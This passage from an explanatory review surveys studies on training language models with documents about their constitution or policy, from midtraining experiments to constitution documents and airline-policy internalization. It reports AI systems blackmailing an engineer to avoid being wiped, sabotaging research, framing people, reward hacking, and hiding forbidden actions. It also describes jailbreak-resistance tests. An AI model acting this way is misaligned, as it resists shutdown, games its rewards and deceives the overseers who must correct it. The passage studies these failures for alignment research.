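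Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with supervised examples followed by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. With a system prompt calling for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so the documents still influenced its behaviour after post-training, but in the opposite direction from before. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

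Adding the good-behaviour documents only in the final 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and took about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the late documents and 13.2% with documents throughout. Each condition had only one training run, so a difference this small may be chance. None of the post-training involved reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now a large part of how developers build leading models.

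### Studies in which the effect fades or fails

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* filled that gap. (Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training.) The researchers took a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and trained copies on 340 million tokens of either the good-behaviour or the bad-behaviour documents from Tice and colleagues. All the copies, including one trained on none of these documents, then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

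The three copies still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though by less than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, the good-behaviour and bad-behaviour copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with no documents. The bad-behaviour copy did better than the good-behaviour copy on one benchmark of concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores were indistinguishable on tests in which the model acts as an agent. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making alignment more prominent to the model.

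After the reasoning training, a difference remained on questions close to the documents but not on tests far from them. OpenAI's summary is that the effects tend to disappear with reasoning training, but the detailed results point at least as much to effects that never spread very far from the documents. These two problems would call for different remedies, and this experiment does not clearly tell them apart.

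Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training contradicts the documents. They invented a shipping office where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher can either follow a written Charter, which never mentions cost, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the Charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew that the Charter favoured was also the cheapest.

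When the Charter later favored a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments, or 2%, changed to choose the cheapest crew over the one the Charter favored. The model then followed the Charter 13% of the time, although in chat it knew and endorsed the Charter about as well as before. The effect of documents about profit-seeking dispatchers was somewhat more robust. Profit-seeking choices fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples followed the Charter instead.

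The 164 examples that outweighed 190 million tokens all favoured price, and they were the only examples that could distinguish the two motives. The other 8,028 fit both equally well. A new clerk who had read the Charter, then watched 164 decisions that went against it and none that upheld it over price, might also conclude that the office no longer used it. Flaws of this kind are common in training data and a developer may not know about them, so the result is still bad news for anyone hoping that documents will protect a policy from them. It is weaker evidence that the documents had taught the model little.

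Another of Baines and colleagues' experiments is closer to description-only training. They fine-tuned models on assignments that always followed the Charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. With the documents added, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the two missing clauses 53% of the time, up from 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did so 37% of the time, up from 26%. However, the documents included many worked demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations of those two clauses with the same quantity of description, the gain shrank "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma. This could mean the share that remained or the share that was lost, but on either reading descriptions alone produced some improvement, between 9 and 25 points in GLM and between 4 and 7 in Gemma. Most conditions had one training run, so the smaller figures could easily be noise.

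Documents can also fail to control what a model learns from later training. Models that learn to hack in reinforcement learning sometimes become broadly misaligned, for instance by using blackmail to stop a monitoring system. A training prompt that presents hacking as acceptable can prevent this, apparently because the model no longer has to see itself as misbehaving. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find and fix flaws.

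The documents seemed to work at first, as Llama 3.3 70B came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. But when the researchers then trained it on coding problems with faulty tests, it learned to hack and became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Some of this difference existed before the reinforcement learning, but mainly on one test. The documents also helped the model discover hacking sooner, much as descriptions of Pangolin helped LLaMA-7B find the bonus for German.

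These documents therefore still had a strong influence after reinforcement learning, but part of it was the opposite of what the researchers intended. A second set, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. After the same reinforcement learning, the model appealed to consequences more often when it answered ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but, at this scale, do not easily override one formed in pretraining. The results fit that conclusion, but with only two cases from one model, other differences between the sets could also explain them.

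### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Training after the documents | What was tested | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | General supervised training or reinforcement learning | Tasks that invite hacking | Small, clearer after reinforcement learning |
| Tice and colleagues | General supervised and preference training | Two-option dilemmas like those in the documents | Large for good behaviour |
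| OpenAI | Reasoning training without safety data | The same dilemmas, chat and agentic tasks | Present on the dilemmas, inconsistent or absent elsewhere |
| Baines and colleagues | Examples of the task, 2% against the policy | Choices between policy and profit | Mostly overridden |
| Jose and Stastny | Reinforcement learning that rewards hacking | Broad misalignment | More misalignment, not less |

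Much of the disagreement comes down to whether later training opposed the documents. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with their constitution-trained models by rewarding them for harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the two were about level. But when the researchers instead rewarded hacking in coding tasks, the constitution-trained models still hacked only about half as often as the original on short writing tasks, which were unlike anything in that training. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found persistence because the later training did not reward the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the effects of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning fits this,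 since that training rewarded harmlessness. (Khursheed and colleagues' models had also trained on compliant answers, so their resistance may owe little to documents.)

The difference between the documents and the test explains OpenAI's result better than a conflict between the documents and the model's other training does. Training on mathematics and coding doesn't obviously conflict with documents about honest AI. The difference between documents and test would also explain much of why Tice and colleagues found large effects and Hu and colleagues found small ones.

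Studies appear to disagree about whether the effects of documents persist better through reinforcement learning or supervised training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, more of the effect survived reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found the reverse with a Gemma 4 model. Documents about the Charter gave an uplift of 34% when followed by supervised examples, but only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Both results would make sense if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already tends to do. Haiku's tendencies included what it had learned from the documents. The Gemma model may have favored the cheapest crew from the start, and the training would not have corrected this because it rewarded that choice as readily as the Charter's. No one has tested this explanation.

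Of the differences between the studies, the effect of including demonstrations is the hardest to judge. Hu and colleagues excluded them and found small effects, while Tice and colleagues used documents full of AI systems making choices and found large ones. But the two studies also differ in model, quantity of text and kind of test. Only Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations with descriptions while holding the rest fixed, and they tested only two clauses of a fictional shipping code.

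## Documents about a written constitution

The shipping Charter was easy to study because no model had seen it before training, but no company uses it. Anthropic, however, trains its Claude models on a written constitution. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about this constitution, then tested them on dilemmas that it does not mention. This is the closest test so far of whether text about a real policy changes a model's behavior, although the documents contained more than descriptions of the policy.

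In the main dilemma, an AI agent has the goal of serving American interests and can read and answer a company's email. It learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him or let the wipe go ahead. In Anthropic's earlier tests, models from across the industry sometimes chose blackmail. Two further dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The models in these experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so they could not have learned about the test during pretraining, as Berglund and colleagues worried models might.

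With the best mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In log-odds, that is a change of about 2.1 nats, roughly twice the gap between Hu and colleagues' pro-hacking and anti-hacking models. The 65% comes from a base model with only a little general chat training, not from any Claude model on sale, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A model that blackmails someone in nearly one run out of five is still far from following its constitution.

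### What the documents contained

Claude wrote the documents using the usual SDF method. Its instructions were to quote the constitution where a real author would, to invent no facts about it, and to make some documents neutral or critical. Another instance of Claude then rewrote each draft to bring it closer to the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of document. Some stated that Claude follows the constitution, and others stated that AI systems in general do. A third kind claimed that a system that follows the constitution in one respect also follows it in the rest. These documents were meant to create a link like the one between Ducky's voice and its advice about friends. The best results came from documents that imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution.

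The documents mostly discuss Claude from the outside, but the training was not limited to descriptions. The instructions also allowed quotations from Claude and whole sample conversations, provided Claude behaved well in them, so a model could have imitated some of what it read. However, the researchers did not write the material around blackmail or similar traps, so the model would not have learned what to do about Kyle from imitation alone.

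A larger collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from just over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Just 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that act in line with the constitution significantly reduced bad choices across the dilemmas. A later set of about 12,000 stories showed AI characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations. Adding these to the other documents cut the rates of bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

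Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological material matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would work as well. A story in which an AI stays calm with a rude user doesn't necessarily convey any particular clause of the constitution. If such stories reduce blackmail, part of the improvement may come from a general expectation that AI systems behave decently, rather than from learning the constitution's policies. Blackmail is also a poor test of this constitution, because almost any code of conduct would forbid it. The comparison models skipped the document stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the constitution's content from the effect of training on a lot of thoughtful prose about AI.

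### Memorized or internalized

The researchers argue that their models had not merely memorized the constitution, because recall, open-ended answers and blackmail scores improved together. This is weak evidence, because the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and conduct separately. If that happened with three models trained on 50, 150 and 300 million tokens, the model with the best recall would also blackmail least, even if nothing it recalled affected its decision. Better documents could also improve both separately. The researchers note that the shorter collections were not random samples of the longest one, though they doubt this matters much.

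A stronger test would hold the amount of text fixed and change what it teaches. One set of documents could drill the constitution's wording, with long quotations and questions about what each section contains, while another applied its principles to unfamiliar cases. If recall improves conduct, the model trained on the first set should behave well. If that model scored well on recall but still blackmailed Kyle, recall scores would be no guide to conduct.

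In another experiment from the same work, the format of the training data affected factual recall more than it affected answers about values. The researchers turned each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content, lightly rephrased. Models trained on the original documents were noticeably better at recalling facts about the constitution than models trained on the chats, and were less prone to make things up. On open-ended questions about values, they did only slightly better.

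Both versions were descriptions, since the assistant in the chats was only talking about itself, so the change of speaker seems to have made the difference. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, and learn from chats mainly how to use the facts they have. Chats in which an assistant confidently reports things the model has never read might teach the model that assistants make things up. Slocum and colleagues also found documents more effective than chats for implanting facts. Articles about the shop's refund rule may therefore teach the assistant what the rule is better than transcripts in which it recites the rule.

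In the other result, reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not the open-ended scores. The researchers say they do not understand why. Perhaps the model had already learned the facts from the documents, and the later training only made the assistant more likely to state them. The result is a small example of what they feared, that a model would get better at stating its constitution without getting better at expressing its values.

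The fall in blackmail is still better evidence that the models acted on the text than any correlation with quiz scores, because the models trained on the documents behaved better in a situation that no memorized passage described.

### Persistence through reinforcement learning

To see whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model similar in size to Claude Haiku. The first had only general supervised training, mostly on mathematics, coding and other harmless work. The second was trained on the constitution documents and then had the same general training. The other two were trained on the documents and then on carefully written chats, which were about harmlessness for one version and the model's own values for the other. All four then had reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

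Only a comparison of the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because those versions differ in nothing else. The other two add demonstrations, which is useful for a developer but makes it harder to tell what caused the result. The advantage of the constitution-trained models lasted through the reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

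The model with no constitution documents improved during this stage too, so the experiment shows only that a head start can survive further training in the same direction. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that rewards it, and Jose and Stastny's results suggest that such a claim would be unwarranted.

### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

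After training on the documents, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with the character they have read about. The difference remained when they added chats in which the assistant answered in line with the constitution, and they found it even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

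This is a version of the amnesiac's problem in a real assistant. The model has read a lot about Claude, and most users would say that it *is* Claude, yet it doesn't apply some of what it has learned about Claude to itself. A quiz on Claude's values would miss this, because the model can answer correctly without connecting the answers to itself. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant has taken on its policy should ask about the assistant both by name and as "you", and should also give it a task.

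The name a model is given affects its behavior as well as its opinions. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 through a version of the sabotage dilemma set in cancer research, changing only the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude and much more under randomly chosen names. The researchers interpret this as the model drifting away from its safety-trained character and falling back on what it learned in pretraining about AI systems, including those in science fiction. On this view, stories about decent AI characters with other names help because they improve what the model falls back on.

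That reading is plausible, but the test compares names in only one scenario, and an unfamiliar name might also make the scenario look more like fiction. The practical warning holds either way, because businesses often rename the assistants they license. If the refund articles all describe "the shop's assistant" but the website calls it Rosie, the shop should test it as Rosie.

### Chats that teach reasons

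Kutasov and colleagues got the biggest improvement for the least text from chats they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one, the security architect of a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude replies that it shouldn't be the one to set that limit, and suggests ways to make the human decision faster. They compared training on these chats with training on scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI itself faces the temptation. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of bad behaviour over the three dilemmas.

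| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with replies that resist temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also discuss the ethics | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

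(These figures should not be compared with the fall from 65% to 19%, which came from a less trained model and the blackmail test alone.)

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI refusing almost the same temptation as in the test improved behaviour surprisingly little. Training worked far better when the replies also reasoned about values, although the action in them was the same. Training on the advice chats matched the result from the largest set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best overall on an older, broader automated audit. The researchers conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing the behaviour alone.

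The advice chats are demonstrations of Claude giving good advice, not descriptions. A version of Claude drafted each reply under an instruction to follow the constitution, then used the relevant section to rewrite it. Leaving out that rewrite raised the rate of bad behaviour from about 1% to 19%, close to the 22% seen with no added training. So the gain depended heavily on answers that the policy had shaped, as in context distillation. But the chats never showed an AI agent facing such a choice itself, so carrying a principle from advice to action is impressive generalization.

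It is less certain that the *reasons* made the difference. A rewrite can also make an answer more honest, cautious and detailed, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the explanations. It would help to train two models on answers that recommend the same actions at the same length, with the constitution's reasons in one set and irrelevant detail in the other. The transcripts also had the model's private reasoning switched off, so "reasons" here means the explanation that the user sees.

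### A control text without values

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) includes a control that the blackmail experiments lacked. Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice chats and stories based on Anthropic's constitution. They then ran almost the same process on a handbook about careful work, which another Claude model had written to contain no values. Each collection had about 45 million tokens, with similar lengths and variety. If the constitution-trained model behaves better than the handbook-trained one, training on more chats and more polished prose cannot be the only reason.

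They trained small add-ons and left the rest of the model frozen. In the main form, the add-on for a weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. The researchers made one add-on from the constitution text (C) and one from the control handbook (K), and subtracted:

W_new = W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

The subtraction should cancel what the two collections share, such as format and tone, and leave what is specific to the constitution. The strength is set by α, which defaults to 1. The result is called a constitutional adapter.

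Most of the tests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. The training text contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the constitution add-on still made several single-message jailbreaks less successful, while the control add-on made them more successful. So further training on harmless material can weaken a model's defences, and the constitution's content more than offset this. Leaving out the control would have led readers to underestimate the effect of that content.

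The constitution add-on raised the share of successful defences against attacks spread over several messages by about 15 percentage points, and the adapter raised it by about 30. Some of the adapter's extra strength probably comes from subtracting the control add-on. The control add-on made the model more compliant, so subtracting it makes the model less compliant, and the model with the adapter did refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests. It also did somewhat worse at coding and using tools. But the increase in refusals can't explain all of the adapter's protection, because a simpler method that pushes the model towards refusing raised refusals of harmless requests by a similar amount and gave less than a third of the protection against these attacks.

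A summary of the constitution in the system prompt only partly reproduced these effects. It worked about as well as the adapters against short attacks. But when Lowet and Kurzeja put long passages from old books between the prompt and the attack, the prompt's protection faded until the model did worse than one with no such prompt, while the adapters kept working. In simulated conversations that probed for misaligned behaviour, the adapters brought large improvements and the summary had no significant effect. As in Ye and colleagues' test, training achieved more than the prompt, though a fairer comparison would put the whole constitution in the prompt.

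The adapters also bear on the problem of names, because Lowet and Kurzeja filtered out text that mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and their stories were about AI characters in general. The Qwen assistant therefore could not have applied the constitution by recognising either name. The advice chats may have linked the constitution to the assistant instead, since they put the model directly in the assistant's role. The study's main limitation as evidence about descriptions is that its training text consisted of demonstrations of advice and of characters acting well, and nobody has yet run the same control on documents that only describe the policy. The effects were also smaller and less consistent in the three other model families, where no model tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

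### Reflections from the start of pretraining

All of this training came after a model had already learned about the world. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put a constitution into pretraining from the first step. They wrote their own constitution with numbered articles and had a language model add short notes to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each note is a first-person reaction to the document and cites the articles that apply. After a web page on how to defraud an insurer, for example, a note might read "I would not help with this" and cite an article on honesty. A marker preceded each note, and the same marker opened the assistant's turns in later chat training.

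They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on the notes throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same notes only near the end, in midtraining. Both then had supervised chat training on replies written in the same reflective voice. On two-option moral dilemmas that the training did not target, the model that had the notes throughout chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the one that got them late. It also scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. Adding the notes late was enough to make the model resistant to jailbreaks.

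The timing result conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents did nearly as well as documents spread throughout pretraining. Model size may be part of the reason, since in Minder and colleagues' smaller models (1.7 billion parameters), early notes had an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas. The texts also differ, since Tice and colleagues used whole documents about AI decisions, while Minder and colleagues used notes averaging 53 tokens.

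The result that seems to count most against description-only training comes from a side experiment by Minder and colleagues, who rewrote the notes in the third person. On questions about the constitution, the smaller model then scored close to one that had never seen any notes. A first-person note demonstrates the persona judging something, while a third-person note is closer to a description, so this looks like evidence that descriptions don't work. But the documents about Claude's constitution were mostly in the third person, and they had a large effect on blackmail.

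A mismatch with the later chats may explain the difference. Minder and colleagues found that the early notes improved choices in the dilemmas only when the chat training used replies in a matching voice. They call this persona binding, because the assistant has to take on the character learned in pretraining. Third-person notes would have matched first-person replies less well. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, the name Claude could link the documents to the assistant, and the model was far larger. This explanation fits the persona reading of Ducky, but supporting it would require an experiment that changed the voice of the notes and the chats together.

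They also tested whether something learned only in pretraining could affect the assistant's answers. They removed every chat that cited a particular article, trained on the rest, and asked questions that called for that article. A model without the notes never cited it. Averaged over five articles, the model with early notes did so at 21% of its usual rate, though it never cited one article that had been rare in pretraining. The assistant had clearly learned some of the constitution from the notes. But citing an article is closer to recalling it than to acting on it, and the model had already seen how to cite articles in the notes.

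Every model got worse on values after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, but the early models kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples largely reversed the decline. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. This goes well beyond their evidence, because they tried only one kind of post-training on small models and did not test reinforcement learning. They also scored the dilemmas by the probability of each option, because small models often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The claim would be hard to test on a large model, since ordinary pretraining text contains many examples of people being honest, kind and fair.

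### How far the training carries

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail-style tests. Seven months after that work appeared, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, was much less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

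Lindsey is giving a judgement about many models and training runs, and he offers no experiment to compare with the fall from 65% to 19%. His judgement still deserves weight because his team investigates failures that standard tests miss. The two accounts are also compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen narrow generalization in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. They used the constitution documents and advice chats to address this problem, and warned that a clean score on three invented dilemmas could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

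## Long policies with conditional rules

A generally decent model can refuse to blackmail anyone without having learned a specific clause against it, but it can't infer from good character how many bags an airline's silver members may check in economy. If a model gets such rules right with no policy in its prompt, it must have learned the clauses themselves, or at least the behaviour they prescribe.

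A few results suggest that tone is the easier thing to learn. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, moved various texts from the prompt into the weights and measured how much of each text's benefit the model kept:

share kept = (score after training − original score) / (score with the text in the prompt − original score)

After training, models kept about 95–100% of the effect of having persona instructions, such as a power-seeking persona, in the prompt. For notes on serving airline and retail customers, one version of the method kept 38.5% of the effect, and the other left the model worse than before. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the customer-service notes raised success only from 60.3% to 64.7% when they were in the prompt, so the 38.5% is a share of a 4.4-point gain. The notes were also tips drawn from past attempts, not the company's policy, and the same model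 kept nearly all the benefit of similar notes about household tasks.

### One baggage rule, worked through

Liu and colleagues, who supplied the formal definition of internalization, studied business rules directly. One of their examples comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers. Its airline policy gives each passenger a number of free checked bags:

| Membership | Basic economy | Economy | Business |
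|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Silver | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gold | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Every extra bag costs $50, so the charge is

fee = 50 × max(0, bags − passengers × allowance)

A silver member is flying alone in economy with one checked bag and asks to add another. The agent has to look up her membership, then her cabin, and find that the policy allows her two free bags, so the second bag costs nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 had the full policy in its prompt and looked up both facts, but still charged her $50.

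An assistant that had learned only a rough version of this rule, "one more free bag for each step up in cabin or membership", would get eight of the nine cells right. It would fail on gold members in business class, who get three bags rather than four. A test would need to include that cell to show whether the assistant had learned the actual rule.

Current models struggle with rules like these even when given the text. In *RuleTrek* (2026), the best of 11 leading models scored 60.43% at applying rules in complicated scenarios, even with a verified map of the relevant rules. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which puts a long handbook in the prompt, the best agent failed 63.8% of tasks.

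### Policies made to order

Real policies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, so Liu and colleagues wrote a program that generates artificial ones. In their main tests, each policy has five tasks, each requiring the agent to calculate five values from database records. The difficulty depends on how deeply the rules nest if-else choices, from one to three levels. The agent succeeds at a task only if every action is correct. The records have names like "Profile-2-Attribute-7", so the agent can't rely on common sense about airlines or shops.

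With the policy in the prompt, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 82% of tasks at depth one, 62% at depth two and 53% at depth three. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell much further, from 75% to 6%.

After training, the prompt contains an identifier such as "#P12301" in place of the policy text, along with an instruction to answer from the policy the model has already learned. This replacement shortens the input by up to 97.3%. The training data always refer to the policy by the same identifier, so it can act as a retrieval cue, much as a chatbot's name did in the Pangolin tests. In a real company, other software would choose the right identifier for each request.

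Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on four policies at once, and its success rate on each was within two percentage points of that of a model trained on that policy alone. So the model can learn several policies without confusing them, at least at depth one, the only depth tested. How much the identifiers contribute to this is less clear, because no test used the same tasks without them.

### Training data for four kinds of clause

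Before training the model, Liu and colleagues had it sort the policy's clauses into four kinds, then generated different data for each kind.

| Kind of clause | Example from the airline policy | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds take 5 to 7 business days | Paraphrases, questions and answers |
| Behavioural | Get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking | The same, plus about 1,000 examples of an assistant complying |
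| Simple conditional | Cancel a trip only if the customer has not flown any of it | Paraphrases, questions on every branch, 5,000 worked scenarios |
| Complex conditional | The baggage allowance | The same as for simple conditionals |

A worked scenario for the baggage rule would invent a customer with a certain membership, cabin and number of bags, then calculate the fee. The researchers also added trajectories, complete records of an agent carrying out a task, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. The model first learned to predict every word of this mixture. I call this stage policy training.

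 It then trained on the trajectories alone, from 1,000 to 30,000 of them.

The training goes beyond descriptions, because worked scenarios show the rule being applied and trajectories show the whole task. A policy with five tasks at depth two can yield up to 125,000 worked scenarios but fewer than 1,000 questions and answers about what the policy says.

In the sorting step, the model found every complex conditional in τ-bench's policies but missed 40% of the factual clauses and 45% of the behavioural ones.

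### Results at the deepest level

The table gives success rates on policies with rules nested three deep.

| Model and training | 1,000 trajectories | 30,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, trajectories alone | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, policy training first | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, trajectories alone | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-32B, policy training without worked scenarios | 0.09 | 0.44 |
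| Qwen3-32B, policy training first | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Policy training improved both models' scores at every number of trajectories and reduced the drop in scores at greater depths. When trained on 30,000 trajectories alone, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.98 at depth one and 0.52 at depth three. With policy training added, it scored 0.99 and 0.85.

Qwen2.5-32B had scored just 0.01 with the policy in its prompt, so the trained model went far beyond copying the prompted one.

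Qwen3-32B scored 0.53 with the policy in its prompt before training, and 0.47 after training. But the reasoning in these trajectories was hand-made. When Liu and colleagues used reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written, the model reached 0.58 after policy training and 30,000 trajectories. (The table with this result gives the setting as three tasks and depth five, but its other figures match those for five tasks and depth three, so the labels are probably swapped.) The earlier shortfall may therefore have come more from the style of the examples than from any limit on what the weights can hold.

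Removing the worked scenarios lowered Qwen3-32B's success at every quantity of trajectories, yet at least half of the gain from policy training remained. The paraphrases and questions may account for some of this remaining gain. But the remaining data also included examples of compliant behaviour and a copy of the trajectories, so the model saw the trajectories in both stages. None of the conditions in Liu and colleagues' tables uses the paraphrases and questions alone, which would be the most informative comparison for judging the effect of descriptions.

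They also tried the method on τ-bench, which covers an airline and a shop, although the results table names only the shop. Qwen3-32B produced 282 successful trajectories for its own training. After training on trajectories alone, it completed 27 of 115 test tasks (23.48%). With policy training as well, it completed 33 (28.70%), compared with 31 (26.96%) with the policy in its prompt. Every result in the study comes from a single run, which matters little for the 33-point gap on the generated policies, but a gap of two tasks could easily be chance.

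### Removing the text during training

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, kept the policy in the prompt during training and removed it afterwards. The policies were decision trees up to six layers deep about the contents of pictures, and the results were close to random. *SE-Bench* (2026) similarly found that models stored the documentation's contents in their weights only when they trained without it in view. A likely reason is that training does little to make a model store a rule it can already read in its prompt.

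Like Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues first trained their model on the policy text alongside worked answers. They then used reinforcement learning in which the model made some attempts with the policy in its prompt and others without it, and learned from all of them as if the policy had been absent. This raised accuracy by as much as 70.7 percentage points over imitating worked reasoning alone.

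*SKILL0* (2026) gradually withdraws "skills", which are written advice on how to do a type of task, during reinforcement learning. By the end, a small model scored 87.9 on household tasks without the advice and 86.3 with it. This is a good result for internalization, but a model can recall general advice about finding and heating objects imprecisely and still succeed, which is much less true of a baggage table.

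Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, trained models on their own successful work after deleting the skill text from the prompt. The models still referred to the missing text in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. Masking or rewriting such references in the training data removed most of them from the test runs without reducing task success, so the models did not need to mention the skill text to benefit from it.

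### Better at the tasks, worse at the questions

The study of generated policies tested recall. Qwen3-32B answered questions about the policy, such as how to calculate a particular value, and another model graded the answers. The table compares these grades with task success at depth three, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training and measure | 1,000 trajectories | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
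| Trajectories alone: tasks | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Trajectories alone: questions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Policy training, then trajectories: tasks | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Policy training, then trajectories: questions | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Both in one fine-tuning stage: tasks | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Both in one fine-tuning stage: questions | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

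As the number of trajectories increased from 1,000 to 30,000, task success after policy training almost tripled, while the score on questions about the policy fell by more than three-quarters. A company that chose between these models by their question scores would have picked the 1,000-trajectory model, which failed 84% of its tasks. Without policy training, the model completed 36% of tasks but could not answer any questions about the policy, as in the example of the shop assistant trained only on transcripts.

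A model can do the tasks well without forgetting the policy. When the researchers mixed all the training data into one stage, the score on questions held at 0.61 and task success reached 0.42. The decline therefore seems to come from training on trajectories last. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model learns hard-coded solutions from the trajectories instead of learning to understand the rules.

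However, a lower score on questions does not prove that the model lost the rules. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) similarly warns that a fine-tuned agent's outputs can get worse while the underlying rule survives. Qwen3-32B's general ability to follow instructions stayed about level throughout. Perhaps the identifier, after appearing in 30,000 trajectories, had come to prompt the model to start a task instead of answering a question. Asking about the same rules in several formats would help test this.

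Changing a rule reveals more about what a model has learned than asking about the rule does. When the prompt announced that part of the policy had changed, the model trained on trajectories alone failed every task, which suggests that it had learned fixed habits. With policy training, success under changed rules rose from 0.09 to 0.25 as the number of trajectories increased, even though the model got worse at answering questions about the rules. The model therefore had some ability to revise rules that it could no longer describe well.

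The trained model had much more trouble when the whole policy was replaced. With the new policy in the prompt, it succeeded on only 5–8% of tasks, compared with 53% for the original model. The trained model may have kept applying the old rules, or it may have become worse at reading long policies. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. Either would be a problem for a business that revises its policy every few months.

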